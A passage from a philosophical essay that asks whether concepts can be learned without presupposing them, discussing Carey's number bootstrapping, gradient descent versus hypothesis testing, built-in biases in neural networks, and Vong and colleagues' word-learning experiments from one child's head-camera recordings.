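4. The child matches the order of the list with the order of the groups, and concludes that each word stands for one more thing than the word before it.

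Anyone who takes the fourth step can work out what "seven" means without already having a concept of seven. Carey supports this account by noting that people without a list of number words, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of number abilities beyond the original three.

Rey objects that step 4 assumes too much. What the child has learned about "one" to "four" fits the rule that each word adds one thing, but it also fits the rule that each word adds one thing up to four and two things after that. To choose the first rule, the child seems to need the idea of "one more", which is a large part of what the account was meant to explain. Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" raises the same problem for learning in general.

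Carey replies that psychologists have to discover which conclusions children draw and what prevents them from drawing others. The content of "one more" also has a source in the infant's memory. When an infant is keeping track of two toys and a third appears, its memory adds one item. The infant follows this rule without having a symbol for it, and bootstrapping produces the symbol.

Whether this is circular depends on whether a rule that a system merely follows is already a concept. If a concept must be available for many different thoughts, this rule doesn't qualify, and Carey's account explains how a concept can come from something that isn't yet one. It doesn't explain how concepts could come from nothing, and Carey doesn't claim that it does.

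A computer model by Piantadosi and colleagues suggests another explanation of the same development. It learned to count up to ten by testing more than 11,000 hypotheses, and went through roughly the same stages as children. But it started with concepts of groups of one, two, three and four things and with powerful logical operations, so it fits Fodor's premises. Carey replies that nobody has shown that young children have such logical resources, but concedes that if they do, learning to count may add nothing they couldn't already express.

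Children also get the list of number words from adults, so their bootstrapping relies on borrowed material. Scientists can bootstrap without being given the words. Johannes Kepler, for example, coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun emitted that moved the planets, and gradually gave it content by comparing it with light and magnetism.

### Whether gradient descent tests hypotheses

Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. For each weight w, it calculates how the error L would change if the weight increased very slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

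new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The number η sets the size of the step.

Carey says a learner tests hypotheses if it considers alternatives and chooses among them on the evidence. Gradient descent uses evidence but doesn't consider alternatives in this sense. At each step the network has one set of weights, and the algorithm calculates how to change them without comparing them with other sets.

Fodor's puzzle arises only if the learner has to state its hypothesis using the concept it is trying to learn. Machine learning researchers call all the functions that a network could compute its "hypothesis space", so one could call each set of weights a hypothesis and each adjustment a test. But a list of weights isn't a statement about dogs. Carey makes a similar point about the buntings. An observer can list every direction that a bird might have learned to treat as north, but the bird doesn't represent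 any of them as possibilities beforehand.

Fodor argued that if a neural network's state for dogs is a pattern over many simpler features, the network has built one representation out of others, and the same puzzle arises for the simpler ones. This would be convincing if the simpler features had been there from the start, but a network's weights are usually random before training, and it learns its features at the same time as the states that depend on them. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that such networks show, more generally, that we can explain how a new representation develops without mentioning what any earlier representation was about. People may acquire some features in a similar way, since *How we learn about things we don’t already understand* cites substantial evidence that learning to categorise things also creates new perceptual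 features.

Fodor's puzzle therefore doesn't apply to gradient descent. This doesn't show that the states gradient descent produces are concepts or that they refer to anything. A trained model may test hypotheses in Fodor's sense, for example when it writes down several explanations of some data and rejects all but one. But by then it is using what it learned earlier.

### What current systems start with

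Childers and colleagues argue that neural networks need built-in biases, and that this counts against empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, replies that empiricists never denied innate structure. Quine called the behaviourist "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". Quine's opponent, Noam Chomsky, agreed that the dispute was about what kind of structure is innate.

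A general learning bias makes some patterns easier to learn than others, whatever the patterns are about. An innate concept would let a system treat various things as dogs, or as objects, before it had learned anything. A borrowed concept comes from people, through the words, labels or rewards they choose.

A language model's architecture is a general bias, because attention works the same way on recipes and computer code. Many image networks go further and apply the same feature detectors at every position, which treats a pattern as the same wherever it appears. This is an assumption about space, but it doesn't enable the network to refer to anything in particular.

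Tokenisation is a less obvious case. It biases how a model divides text, but the divisions don't follow people's concepts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two. The text itself, however, is full of borrowed concepts, because whoever wrote "dog" had already decided that something was a dog and used the same word for it as everyone else.

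Cutting an image into square patches relies much less on borrowed concepts, since the patch edges run across dogs and sofas alike. It favours patterns among neighbouring pixels but doesn't separate one object from another.

Training objectives differ in how much they build in. Next-token prediction isn't specific to any kind of thing. DINOv2's objective, which rewards consistent results for different views of an image, builds in more. Its designers chose which alterations the network should ignore, such as changes of colour, using their own knowledge of objects, including that a dog is still a dog in different light. This is still a bias rather than a concept, because it applies to every image and doesn't pick out dogs.

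Captions and labels are the clearest examples of borrowed concepts. Someone who captions a photograph "a dog on a sofa" settles several parts of the qua problem by mentioning a dog rather than a mammal, fur or pixels. Human ratings draw on people's concepts less directly, through scores.

None of these is clearly an innate concept. The closest equivalent occurs when developers build one system from another. A robot model built from a vision-language model begins its movement training with states that the earlier model learned from captions. These states are built in from the robot model's perspective, but they ultimately come from people.

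### Learning words from one child's recordings

Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a network could learn about words without strong built-in assumptions. They used 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the child's parents. One part of the network had already learned from the child's videos without any words. They then trained the network to give similar vectors to frames and utterances that occurred together and different vectors to those that did not.

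In the main test, the network received a word, such as "ball" or "crib", and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% by chance. CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues trained the network on shuffled data, in which the frames no longer matched the utterances, it did little better than chance. The network trained on the original, matched data also scored about 35% on 64 words with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, so it had learned something it could apply beyond the child's home.

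In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake extended the work to more than 500 hours of recordings from three children and used software to transcribe the speech. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with what they referred to, so the earlier result didn't depend on one child's surroundings.

These experiments are good evidence that learning to match some words with pictures doesn't require an innate concept of a ball or a crib. But the network had the help of transcripts, which divided the stream of sound into words and spelled "ball" the same way whoever said it and however it sounded. Software that transcribes speech provides the same help, but it has usually learned from people's transcripts. The parents helped even more by saying "ball" for the red one and the striped one, but not for an orange, which showed the network which things belonged together. A child gets this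 help from parents too, but has to find the words in the sound.

### Three readings of "without presupposing concepts"

On a weak reading, "without concepts supplied in advance" means only that the system itself doesn't need the concept of a dog before one of its states can refer to dogs. Its designers, teachers and raters can still have that concept and any others.

A medium reading also rules out other people supplying the concept of a dog through words, labels or rewards, but it permits general biases and goals. Taddeo and Floridi's strict reading allows no semantic resources except those the system develops for itself. The table shows, for each reading, whether each position is compatible with reference (or, in one case, understanding) that starts without concepts.

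| Position | Weak | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking something out requires concepts | Only for borrowed names | No | No |
| Causal contact comes first | Yes | Yes, for objects | Doubtful |
| Understanding requires acquaintance | Yes, on Russell's version | Yes, on Russell's version | Unclear |
| Reference comes from human speakers | Yes | No | No |
| Training gives states their referents | Yes | Yes, if people's concepts don't shape the data or rewards | No, for artificial systems |
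| Relations among states are enough | Yes, for meaning | Yes, for meaning, if the relations don't come from people's text | Doubtful |

The weak reading excludes little, since even Devitt and Sterelny let later speakers borrow a name without the concept that its first user needed.

The medium reading separates the positions more clearly. It excludes reference inherited from speakers, because the speakers supply the concepts. It still allows reference through causal contact with objects, because the rules vision uses to separate objects are general biases. It also allows reference through training on something like the record of a natural process. The recordings of one child don't qualify, because they include the parents' words, but the part of the network that learned only from video comes closer.

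On the strict reading, probably no artificial system qualifies. People choose its objective and usually its data, and Taddeo and Floridi count even an unsupervised network's built-in biases as semantic help. This result does little to support the view that reference requires concepts, because an individual child fails the same test and the child's words still refer to things.
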